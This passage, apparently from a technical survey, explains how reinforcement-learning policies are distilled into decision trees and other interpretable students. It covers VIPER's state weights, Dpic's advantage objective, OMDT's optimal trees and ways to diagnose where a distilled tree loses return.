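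DAgger does not ensure that ε is small, either. Its theorem guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of the students does nearly as well as the best single student in the class could have done on all the collected states. More rounds will not help if no tree within the size limit can copy the network well.

### VIPER line by line

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the teacher, although a wrong push does far more harm when the pole is about to fall. A small tree cannot copy every decision, so it should prioritize those where a mistake does the most harm. VIPER (Bastani et al.) adds this priority to DAgger. Its inputs are the task, the teacher, the teacher's Q-values, the number of episodes per round (M) and the number of rounds (N).

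1. **Start with an empty dataset D, and let the teacher be the first policy to act.**
2. **Run the latest policy for M episodes.** Label every state it visits with the teacher's action. From the second round on, the latest policy is a tree.
3. **Add the labelled states to D.**
4. **Draw a new training set from D.** The probability of drawing a record is proportional to the weight of its state, w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). This is the gap between the teacher's value for the state and the Q-value of the worst action there.
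5. **Fit a tree to the new training set with CART.**
6. **Repeat steps 2 to 5 until N trees exist, then test them and return the best.**

Step 4 contains the new idea. Suppose the two pushes have Q-values of 98.0 and 97.9 when the pole is upright, and 60 and 5 when it is about to fall. The weights are then 0.1 and 55, so VIPER is 550 times as likely to draw the second record. CART needs no modification because, on average, counting errors in the redrawn set is the same as counting weighted errors in D.

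The best of the 80 noisy test scores in step 6 is partly due to luck, so an engineer should run the winning tree again on fresh episodes before reporting its return.

A policy-gradient teacher outputs no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight is about 4.6 if the teacher pushes left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01, and zero if both probabilities are 0.5. This substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where better actions receive exponentially higher probabilities. Ordinary training does not guarantee that relationship. Without it, the weight reflects the teacher's confidence, which may be high in states where the choice of action matters little.

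### What the bound promises

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. Let ε_w be the average weighted error in training, so that a disagreement in a state of weight 55 adds 55 rather than 1. With high probability, and after enough rounds, one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − Tε_w − c

where c grows at most logarithmically. DAgger's bound has uTε in place of Tε_w. It charges every disagreement at the highest price found anywhere in the task, while the new bound charges each one according to its own state.

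If c is ignored, a 200-step cart-pole episode with 1% disagreement has a possible loss of one step when every disagreement falls in a state of weight 0.5, since ε_w is about 0.005. When every disagreement falls in a state of weight 150, ε_w is 1.5 and the possible loss is 300 steps. DAgger's bound, with u at 200, gives 400 steps in both cases. The advantage over DAgger's bound is therefore large only if the student is accurate in the critical states.

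A corridor example from the same paper shows why counting disagreements with the teacher can mislead. The agent starts in the middle. A hatch one cell before the left end leads to a reward of T, and the right end gives slightly less than T. The teacher goes left and takes the hatch. The only possible students are "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the hatch, which it misses, so it gets no reward. "Always right" disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly T. Counting disagreements therefore selects "always left", whereas adding up the Q-value that each action loses selects "always right".

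However, VIPER's weights measure what the worst action would lose, rather than what each action loses. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no hatch ends the episode, so the worst action loses everything in every cell between the two ends. All these cells therefore get the same weight, and the weighted count selects "always left" again. The weights are exact when there are two actions, as in cart-pole, but with three or more they can exaggerate the loss from a harmless disagreement.

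The guarantee does not strictly cover trees. It relies on a "no-regret" learner, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Refitting to all the data has this property when the error is a strongly convex function of the student's parameters (roughly, a bowl shape with a single lowest point), because new data then shift the best fit only slightly. A tree's error does not have this shape, so one more batch of records can change the test at the root and everything below it. CART may also miss the best tree because it picks one split at a time. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call their use of CART a heuristic.

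Even for students that the theorem covers, the required number of rounds is very large, because it grows with the square of T times the square of the largest weight. If T and the largest weight are both 200, the product is 1.6 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors, whereas Bastani and colleagues used 80 for Pong. The bound is a good reason to weight the states, but only test episodes can show how well a particular tree will perform.

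### VIPER's results and later reruns

The clearest evidence for the weights came from experiments on Pong by Bastani and colleagues in 2018. They describe the tree's input as seven-dimensional but list eight quantities: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the teacher, a DQN, scored 21. The researchers collected ten episodes per round and compared the smallest trees that reached a given score when trained with and without the weights.

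| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point of score made the VIPER tree six times as large. Someone who wanted to read the tree might well give up that point for a smaller tree. Bastani and colleagues cared about size mainly because larger trees slowed the computer proofs.

The three-node cart-pole tree achieved the maximum score of 200. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes, and its return was only about 4% lower than the network's. Half-cheetah's actions are continuous forces, so each leaf holds numerical force values rather than a choice from a fixed set of actions.

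Later experiments suggest that such a small loss is not typical of hard tasks. Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah teacher scored 8,898 and their tree 5,023, a loss of 44%. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the return fell from 3,917 for the teacher to 1,815 for the tree. They attribute the losses to their limit of 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as the 2018 tree had. Their half-cheetah tree still outscored the 2018 tree, which reached 4,014, so a strong teacher can be worth using even when the tree loses much of its return.

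*DiPRL* reran VIPER with PPO teachers. The tree matched its teacher on cart-pole but scored 164 to the teacher's 283 on LunarLander. On DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, it scored 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97. Poor sample weights may partly explain these gaps, since PPO teachers supply no Q-values, and so may the size of the trees.

An engineer whose tree performs well but is too large can prune it. Ringer and Tokic run the tree, count how often each node is used, and delete the least-used nodes in batches. After each batch they measure the return again, and if it has dropped too far, they split the batch to find the nodes that mattered. On a LunarLander version with continuous engine power, a 1,024-leaf tree averaged 236.5 and a 32-leaf tree still averaged 206.4. But trees of 116 to 126 leaves from the same pruning run averaged only 137 to 164. Some of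 this may be noise, because scores vary a lot between episodes. Pruning may also have removed a rarely used node that prevented crashes. Ringer and Tokic recognise this danger, which is why they check the return after every batch.

### Giving every action its own price

VIPER's weights make CART prioritize the states that matter, but CART still treats all wrong actions in a state as equally wrong. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) fits the tree to a different objective. Its algorithm, Dpic, scores each action by the teacher's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is negative for an action worse than the teacher's usual behaviour. Dpic looks for the tree with the lowest total of −A(s, tree(s)) over the recorded states. In the corridor, this objective selects "always right", because a step to the right adds nothing to the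 total while there is still time to turn back.

The new objective requires a new rule for choosing splits. If both halves of a split would keep the same lowest-loss action, the total loss stays the same, so CART cannot rank such splits by total loss. Li and colleagues therefore use entropy, which measures how evenly the loss is spread over the actions. Under this rule, a split counts as an improvement if it makes the lowest-loss action stand out more clearly, even if no action changes yet.

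Dpic records only the teacher's trajectories. Li and colleagues object that DAgger adds states the teacher might never visit, and that training on them makes the tree less like the teacher. But the losses from the tree's actions add up to the lost return only when they are summed over the states the tree visits. The teacher's states are a fair substitute when the tree is large enough to stay close to the teacher. For smaller trees, Li and colleagues add a fixed penalty for every disagreement, so the tree is again trained partly to copy the teacher.

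Their cart-pole results, averaged over ten runs with a teacher that scored 200, show why the penalty is necessary:

| Node limit | Plain copying | VIPER's weights, teacher's states only | Dpic | Dpic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

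A tree trained only on the estimated loss in return from each action was useless with three nodes but the best in the table with 31. Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of 18 cases. This count slightly overstates Dpic's performance, because Li and colleagues tried five penalty sizes and kept the one with the best return.

The table also shows that VIPER's weights were often no better than plain copying when the student never got to act. In Pong, with the tree size capped at 80, full VIPER scored 21.0, while the version restricted to the teacher's states scored −7.6. Most of VIPER's success in that test evidently came from DAgger's repeated data collection. Adding Dpic's action penalties to the restricted version brought it level with full VIPER, and the states it visited were closer to the teacher's, at a distance of 0.087 against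 0.345 on a standard statistical measure. This is a strong argument for using such penalties when letting a bad student act would be unsafe.

### Students that use formulas and curves

A leaf with a fixed action suits a choice between left and right. When the action is a continuous force, a tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, replace the tree with a list of reference points, each with its own linear formula. The controller finds the reference point nearest to the current state and applies its formula. For MountainCar with a continuous force, one formula is

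force = −0.435 × position + 0.738 × velocity + 0.965

It applies near a position of −0.018 and a velocity of 0.041, where it pushes towards the goal with a force of about 1, the maximum.

The algorithm starts with one region and runs the teacher one episode at a time. It fits each formula to the teacher's actions in its region. It adds a reference point where the error along a trajectory grows too large, and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas have become similar. On MountainCar, the 40 students averaged 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the teacher, and the best student had 32 regions.

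The second task, SimpleGoal, was to cross a square to a goal without entering a pit in the middle. The 85 students averaged 12.66 against 16.60, and the best student used 13 regions. Deproost and colleagues found that the students failed to avoid the pit from several important states beside it. The design makes this failure likely, because the algorithm records only states the teacher visits and gives an error beside the pit no more weight than an equal error in open ground. The regions are also harder to read than the formulas, as Deproost and colleagues admit, because a region's border depends on the positions of all the neighbouring reference points.

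*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes their next version, which uses the teacher's Q-values to place new regions. In each region, it finds the states where the student's action has the lowest Q-value, groups them into clusters, and puts a new reference point at the centre of each cluster. This favours states where the student makes harmful mistakes, but a low Q-value can also mean that the state is hopeless whatever the controller does. Subtracting the Q-value from the teacher's value for the state would remove that ambiguity.

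In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) distilled a neural network policy for an offshore wind farm in Belgium into additive models. The farm sells its power in advance and pays or earns an imbalance price for any deviation from the schedule. The controller chooses how far to deviate every minute, but the price becomes final only after the 15-minute settlement period ends. The teacher network has five inputs. The student has the usual curves for single inputs, plus heat maps for pairs of inputs.

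The first student had five curves and ten heat maps. Bruninx and colleagues then removed or replaced effects that a market expert could not justify. One such effect made the controller produce more after a surplus had built up earlier in the period. This was reasonable if the surplus came from the controller's own decisions, but not if it came from a bad wind forecast. The revised student has one curve and six heat maps. Finally, they weighted each training record by how much more the teacher had earned than a simple price-threshold rule.

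They trained on 18 months of data and tested in a simulator on the following six. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per settlement period:

| Controller | Mean cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Price thresholds | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive, all effects | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive, expert's choice | 0.63 | 80% |
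| Additive, expert's choice, weighted | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural network teacher | 0.21 | 93% |

The expert's changes raised the remaining cost from 0.36 to 0.63, and the weighting then lowered it by almost 8%, to 0.58. Most of the gap to the teacher therefore comes from the need for a model that people can justify to the grid operator. The trees had at most eight leaves, and a larger tree might have come closer to the teacher. Bruninx and colleagues collected only the teacher's states, which is less risky here than in cart-pole because an episode lasts just 15 decisions.

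These weights also differ from VIPER's, which are larger when a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. These are larger when the teacher earned more reward than the simple rule, which usefully reduces the influence of records in which the teacher did worse.

### Keeping only the stressed states

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, changed which states enter the dataset. Their controller has 219 actions, and it relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid of 14 substations by switching equipment between busbars, the conductors inside a substation that join lines, generators and loads. Most of the time the grid is calm and no action matters much, so they kept only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state they kept, they sampled three actions from the teacher's action probabilities.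 They trained two students, a tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total.

The teacher kept the grid running to the end in 37 of 100 test episodes, each lasting up to three weeks. The tree and the forest each did so in 59, while taking no action succeeded in 3. The tree chose the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%, perhaps because the forest averaged over the contradictory labels that random drawing produces. The forest was larger than the tree but performed no better, and people could not read it.

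Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons why the students outperformed their teacher. The teacher's training was incomplete, and it still picked actions partly at random, while the students always take the same action in the same state. An engineer could test the second reason by making the teacher always take its most likely action. If the teacher then performed as well as the students, distillation would explain less of their advantage.

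The tree is also simpler than its 100 leaves suggest, because a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same reconfiguration of one substation. A controller that used only this action would have been a harder baseline to beat than doing nothing. In one of the episodes it completed, the tree still briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

### Choosing among many actions

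In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compare three kinds of student on tasks with larger sets of actions. They call these tasks "multi-action", meaning that the agent picks one action from a long list (9 in Ms. Pac-Man and 18 in Road Runner), not that it performs several at once. ReShap runs the teacher for 1,000 episodes, records every state with the teacher's action, and fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the records. It also calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. These values help explain the policy but don't affect which records the students learn from.

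The linear regression failed badly, with a return close to zero in Road Runner. It predicts the number of the action and rounds it, which treats action 7 as if it lay halfway between actions 6 and 8. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so in a state where 6 and 8 are both reasonable, the regression can choose 7 even if that action makes no sense there. Logistic regression avoids this problem by scoring each action separately and choosing the one with the highest score.

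| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The percentages are shares of the teacher's return. On LunarLander with the DQN teacher, the tree chose the teacher's action in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned less than a quarter of the logistic regression's return. A third teacher, trained with A2C, took the same action throughout both Atari games. Copying it perfectly was therefore no evidence that distillation worked, and Qian and colleagues rightly set those results aside.

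The printed trees stop at a depth of three to fit on the page. The returns come from the full, unpruned trees, so a printed tree shows only the top of the controller that produced those returns.

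## Finding what the distillation lost

When a distilled tree scores lower than its teacher, the engineer needs to know which of the tree's decisions reduced the return. The total score doesn't show this, and fidelity can point to the wrong decisions. An identity that Bastani and colleagues prove while deriving their bound for Q-DAgger is a better guide.

### Putting a price on each action

Let the student control an episode of T steps. In each state s that it reaches, compare the teacher's value V(s) with Q(s, a), the return to expect if the student takes its action a and the teacher controls every later step. The difference, V(s) − Q(s, a), is the price of that one action. Averaged over the student's episodes, the prices add up exactly to the lost return:

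J(teacher) − J(student) = E[ Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

To prove this, note that the Q-value of the student's action equals, on average, the reward plus the teacher's value for the next state, rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). The value lost at step t therefore averages V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). When we add up these losses, the V(sₜ₊₁) subtracted at one step cancels the V(sₜ₊₁) added at the next. The value at the end of the episode is zero, so the sum is V(s₀) minus all the rewards. V(s₀) averages to the teacher's return and the rewards average to the student's, so the losses add up, on average, to the difference between the two returns. If the return is discounted, the same argument works with each loss multiplied by γᵗ.

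Bastani and colleagues write the sum as T times the average loss per step. The proof in their appendix has a misprint that divides the average by T instead of multiplying it.

If the teacher is optimal, the student can't gain Q-value by choosing a different action, because no action has a higher Q-value than the teacher's own. But a student can improve on an imperfect teacher by choosing actions with higher Q-values. When these gains outweigh the losses from its worse choices, the student beats its teacher, as the LunarLander tree that scored 233 points did.

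*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same sum as the objective for a tree that decides when an overloaded language-model service should give lower-quality answers. The teacher is an exactly solved policy, so every price is zero or more. However, the paper takes each state's weight from the solved model, while the identity requires weights based on the states the tree visits. The paper therefore also runs the finished tree in simulation to measure its real cost.

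An engineer can use the identity to find where the tree loses performance by recording the loss from every action and adding up the losses for each leaf. Suppose the teacher balances the pole for 200 steps and the tree for 180. One leaf might handle 175 of the tree's steps at an average loss of 0.02, for a total of 3.5, and another the remaining five at an average loss of 3.3, for a total of 16.5. The second leaf accounts for most of the 20-step gap, so it is the one to repair even though the tree rarely uses it.

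The total also provides a check, since it has to match the measured difference in return. If it doesn't, the teacher's Q-values may be inaccurate, or they may be discounted while the measured returns are not. A simulator can provide better values by restoring the state, taking the student's action, letting the teacher finish the episode, and averaging the returns over several repeats. This also works for a policy-gradient teacher, which has no Q-values.

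The ledger can be misleading. If a push tips the pole past recovery, the ledger records the whole loss at that push and none at later ones, because V is already low. The push with the large loss is the one to study, even if the student's behaviour looks much worse afterwards.

### One disagreement that costs everything

The corridor from the previous section shows how misleading a count of disagreements can be. If an episode lasts T = 30 steps, the corridor has nine cells on each side of the starting cell. The hatch is in the eighth cell to the left and leads to a reward of 30. The last cell on the right gives a reward of 30 − α, which is 29.5 when α = 0.5.

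| Student | Decisions | Disagreements with the teacher | Total price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 29.5 |

"Always left" has a fidelity of 90%, but its one disagreement with the teacher, moving past the hatch, loses the whole reward. "Always right" has a fidelity of 10%. Its first eight disagreements lose no reward, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the hatch in time. Only the ninth, the step into the last cell, loses 0.5.

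The choice of states matters here too. If we add up the losses from "always right" over the states that the teacher visits, the total is zero, because the teacher never goes near the right-hand end. The missing 0.5 appears only when we add them up over the states that the student visits.

### What a better tree could recover

The ledger shows where the return went, but not whether any tree of the same size could have kept it. The cost of restriction, or restriction shortfall, is the part that no such tree could keep, and the search shortfall is the part that a better algorithm could have kept. Since the teacher may also fall short of the best policy,

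conversion loss = cost of restriction + search shortfall − teacher's own shortfall

A weak teacher can therefore make the conversion loss look small, or even negative, while the tree is still far from the best one available.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how restricting a tree's depth reduces its performance. A robot has to leave a maze in which every move has a 10% chance of going astray. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs a depth of at least 4 to express it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, so the restriction adds half a step. If distilling the optimal policy produced a depth-2 tree that took 15 steps, the other 1.7 extra steps would be search shortfall, which the engineer could hope to recover without making the tree larger.

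The best small tree also follows a different strategy from the best policy. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and takes poor actions inside that corner, where the robot seldom ends up. Training a student to imitate the optimal policy cell by cell would not favor this route.

### OMDT as a yardstick

To measure the two parts separately, we need the return of the best tree. For small tasks with known probabilities, Vos and Verwer compute it with OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees). They write the task and the tree together as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

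The part that describes the task has a variable x(s, a) for every state and action, which is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The program maximises the discounted return,

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to one equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side is how often the agent acts in s. The right side is the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals from elsewhere. If these equations are the only constraints, the solution is the best policy of any kind.

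The part that describes the tree consists of yes-or-no variables. At each node, exactly one of them selects a measurement and a threshold, which determine the branch each state follows and so the leaf it reaches. At each leaf, exactly one variable selects an action. A final set of constraints connects the two parts by forcing x(s, a) to zero unless a is the action selected at the leaf that s reaches.

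The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return any tree of that shape could achieve. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal once its return and the bound differ by less than 0.01%. VIPER may find the same tree, but it provides no proof that the tree is optimal.

They compared the two methods on 13 tasks, with a depth limit of 3 (at most seven tests) and a time limit of two hours. VIPER's teacher was an exact solution of each task, so the teacher's shortfall was zero. The scores below are averages of three runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. The last two columns follow from the scores.

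| Task | VIPER | OMDT | Cost of restriction | Search shortfall of VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Inventory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |
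| Computer network 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | at most 0.08 | at least 0.04 |
| Computer network 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | at most 0.41 | unknown |
| Computer network, tree | 0.57 | 0.70 | at most 0.30 | at least 0.13 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 | at most 0.20 | unknown |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 | at most 0.48 | at least 0.62 |

OMDT proved its tree optimal in the first seven tasks. In the other six it ran out of time, so a better tree may exist, in which case the loss from restriction is smaller and the search shortfall larger than measured. On the seven proved tasks, the losses from restriction add up to 0.09 and the search shortfalls to 1.09, so trees with the same number of tests could have recovered nearly everything VIPER lost.

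But that result probably makes small trees look better than they are. When a tree matches the best policy of any kind, the solver can stop at once, because no tree could do better. Optimality is therefore easier to prove on tasks where restricting the policy to a small tree loses little performance, and on five of the seven tasks that loss rounds to zero.

OMDT also needs the probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. The program OMDT solves grows with the number of states, and the solving time can grow exponentially. Tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, takes about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints, and VIPER's tree was much better there. After five minutes, OMDT was behind VIPER on seven of the 13 tasks. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so an engineer would first have to divide its measurements into a finite number of intervals. A coarse version of a task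 is still useful for testing a distillation procedure, because OMDT can find the best tree of a given size for comparison.

Later methods handle larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPaynt, works on whole sets of trees at a time. It computes the best policy that a set could allow and discards the set if that policy is no better than the best tree found so far. Otherwise, it checks whether a single tree can represent the policy and, if not, divides the set further. With 20 minutes per problem, dtPaynt and OMDT performed about equally well on smaller models. On larger models, OMDT never did better at any depth, and on three of them it barely improved on a single-leaf tree while dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum. In most cases neither tool finished its search, so these trees are good but not proven to be the best.

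*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between computing the value of each state under the current tree and solving for the tree that improves most on those values. Its solver branches only on the variables that describe the tree, not on separate variables for every state. Each round has an exact solution, but choosing the best improvement each round may not lead to the best tree overall.

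### Losses from the inputs and the size limit

Some losses arise before any fitting, because the engineer has given the tree inputs or a size limit that rule out a good policy.

A tree may lack a measurement that the teacher uses. The teacher then takes different actions in states the tree can't distinguish, and adding leaves doesn't help. One way to test for this is to grow the tree without a size limit and measure its fidelity on fresh states. If fidelity stays low no matter how many records the tree is fitted to, the inputs are probably missing something.

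The tree may also have all the information but in an awkward form. Whether a pole needs a push depends on its angle and angular velocity together, and a test on one of them at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* deals with this by adding an input called pole urgency,

urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

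where K is a fixed constant. One test on urgency draws the slanted boundary directly. With this input, a tree of depth 7 balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

The researchers didn't fit a tree without the new input, urgency, so it is unclear how much it contributed. They had also added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording, which pushed the pole into near-failures and put recoveries into the data. The proper test is to fit two trees of the same size to the same records, one with urgency and one without, and compare their returns.

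If the tree has too few leaves, its return should rise steadily as the limit rises. Refitting at several sizes takes little compute and gives a useful curve, but the curve doesn't separate the effect of the size limit from the effect of a poor search, because CART may waste the extra leaves. Some tasks do seem to need large trees. On one large maze, the best tree that dtPaynt found within its depth limit of 8 scored only 0.76 on the scale from random to optimal, and a full copy of the optimal policy had 25 times as many tests.

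A tree with few leaves can also use only a few different actions. A tree of depth 3 can use at most eight, and a small tree with fixed actions can do worse than acting at random. But this limit does not always hurt performance. Both methods in the table reached the optimum on the inventory task with eight leaves, although the task has 100 actions.

An almost empty tree is worth trying before blaming the size limit. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for a small tree within a permitted loss, ε, of the optimum. With ε at 0.01, a single node was enough on nearly half of the 38 benchmarks. Such a tree chooses the same action everywhere, or a random one where that action is unavailable. If a tree that simple does as well as the distilled one, the distilled tree's extra tests aren't improving its return.

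### Losses from the teacher's labels

The fitting step treats the teacher's actions as correct answers, and this can go wrong in several ways even when the tree is large enough.

If the student has high fidelity but a low return, the likely cause is that it was fitted to maximize agreement when it should have been fitted to maximize return. The ledger will show a few disagreements that lose a lot of return, like the missed hatch in the corridor. Refitting a tree of the same size with an objective that accounts for these losses, using VIPER's weights or a separate penalty for each action, would confirm this if the return rises while fidelity stays the same or falls.

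A different problem arises when the teacher's choice in some state makes no difference to the return. The four-cell grid of Kohler and colleagues is small enough to follow completely. These are the optimal actions:

| | x ≤ 1 | x > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **y > 1** | right or down | down |
| **y ≤ 1** | right | any (goal) |

One optimal tree goes right when x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Suppose the teacher goes right in the upper left cell and left in the goal cell. The student has two leaves for the teacher's three actions, so one leaf has to cover the whole right-hand column, where the teacher's labels are "down" at the top and "left" at the bottom.

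The student matches the teacher in three of the four cells whether that leaf chooses "down" or "left", so fidelity over the four cells cannot distinguish the two trees. The tree with "down" is optimal, but the tree with "left", when it starts in the upper right cell, goes left, then right, then left again, and never reaches the goal. Measuring how much return each wrong action loses does distinguish them, because a wrong action in the goal cell loses nothing, while going left in the upper right cell loses all of the return.

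Kohler and colleagues used Q-learning to train a teacher on this grid 100 times, for 10,000 steps each time. The teacher consistently reached an optimal policy, no matter how it broke ties between equal Q-values. When it chose the first of the tied actions in a fixed order, it most often learned to go left at the goal, and both DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often. When it broke ties at random, VIPER found an optimal tree almost every time.

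It is a little surprising that VIPER had any trouble. With exact Q-values, its weight for the goal cell would be zero, so the teacher's choice there would be harmless. The learned Q-values there were presumably just unequal enough to give the cell some weight.

An engineer can test for arbitrary choices by changing the order of the actions or the rule for breaking ties, then distilling again. If the student's return changes and the teacher's does not, the student is using up leaves on arbitrary choices. These choices can make the required tree much deeper. In one experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit even in a tree of depth 5.

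The natural fix is to label each state with every action that is good enough and let the tree use any of them. Kinská and colleagues do this, but show that accepting every optimal action can fail. For example, two neighbouring states might each have one action that leads to the goal and one that leads to the other state. If the agent only has to reach the goal eventually, all four actions are optimal, because it can always go to the goal later. But a tree that picks the detour in both states will send the agent back and forth forever. Their tool therefore accepts an optimal action only if it has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal.

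Discounting prevents this loop in theory, since every detour delays the reward and lowers the Q-value. But with γ at 0.99, one wasted step lowers the Q-value by only 1%, which may be less than the error in a network's estimates. An engineer who accepts near-ties should still run the tree and look for loops.

The teacher may also be poor in ways its return doesn't show. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two cart-pole networks that both scored a perfect 500. When they added random noise to the networks' Q-values, one network's return fell at a lower noise level than the other's. They distilled each network into trees that predict Q-values, with one tree per action and a linear formula in each leaf.

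| Teacher | Teacher's return | Students' returns | Students' error in Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust | 500 | 15–19 | 1.13–3.30 |
| More robust | 500 | 54–75 | 1.31–1.60 |

The ranges cover four ways of pruning the trees. Random pushes scored 21.4, so the students of the less robust network were useless. Yet after pruning, some of them predicted their teacher's Q-values more closely than any student of the other network did. The pattern was similar on MountainCar, where students of the less robust network never reached the goal and students of the other network scored close to their teacher. Results were mixed on a third task, a swinging two-link chain.

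Green and Sheppard think the students drifted into states for which the teacher had never learned a good policy. That fits the results, but a fragile teacher can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 75 out of 500 is also a failure and other methods balance the pole with very small trees. Green and Sheppard also compared only one pair of teachers per task.

An engineer can test their explanation directly by letting the student act for a while, handing control to the teacher, and measuring how well the teacher recovers. If the teacher usually fails, its labels in those states are bad, and DAgger will add them to the dataset anyway. The engineer should then train the teacher further, starting from those states.

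### Losses from fitting the tree

Even good labels don't help the student if they come from states it never visits. On the 12×12 frozen lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and its moves often go sideways. VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. When Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs of each tree, they found that VIPER had used some of its eight leaves for the right-hand part of the lake, which the teacher often visits but the student never does. This left too few leaves for the left-hand part, where the student kept falling into holes.

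DAgger's repeated collection doesn't fully fix this, because it adds the student's states to the dataset but keeps the teacher's states from the first round. A leaf that the student almost never enters while in control is a sign of the problem. An engineer can count the visits to each leaf, remove the records from states that the student doesn't reach, and fit another tree of the same size. The new tree may reach different states, so the engineer then needs to do another run.

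A robot example by Kinská and colleagues shows how much space such states take up. The robot has to cross a hillside to a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding south. A tree that copies one optimal controller exactly needs 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that cannot affect the result, such as those in a column the robot never enters, reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. If the probability of success is allowed to drop by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

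The tool computes the exact value of the finished tree from a model of the task, so the loss is guaranteed to stay within the permitted limit. Without such a model, an engineer can only estimate the loss from test episodes, which may not include a rare but disastrous state.

The remaining possible cause of the loss is CART, which chooses one split at a time without looking ahead. The XOR task in the table isolates this problem. Its states are points scattered on a square. In the usual version of XOR, one action is right when both coordinates are on the same side of the middle, and the other is right when they are on opposite sides. A tree can solve this with three tests by splitting on one coordinate and then splitting each half on the other. But the first split leaves an even mixture of the two actions in each half, so it has no immediate benefit, and CART may instead choose an accidental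 split near the edge.

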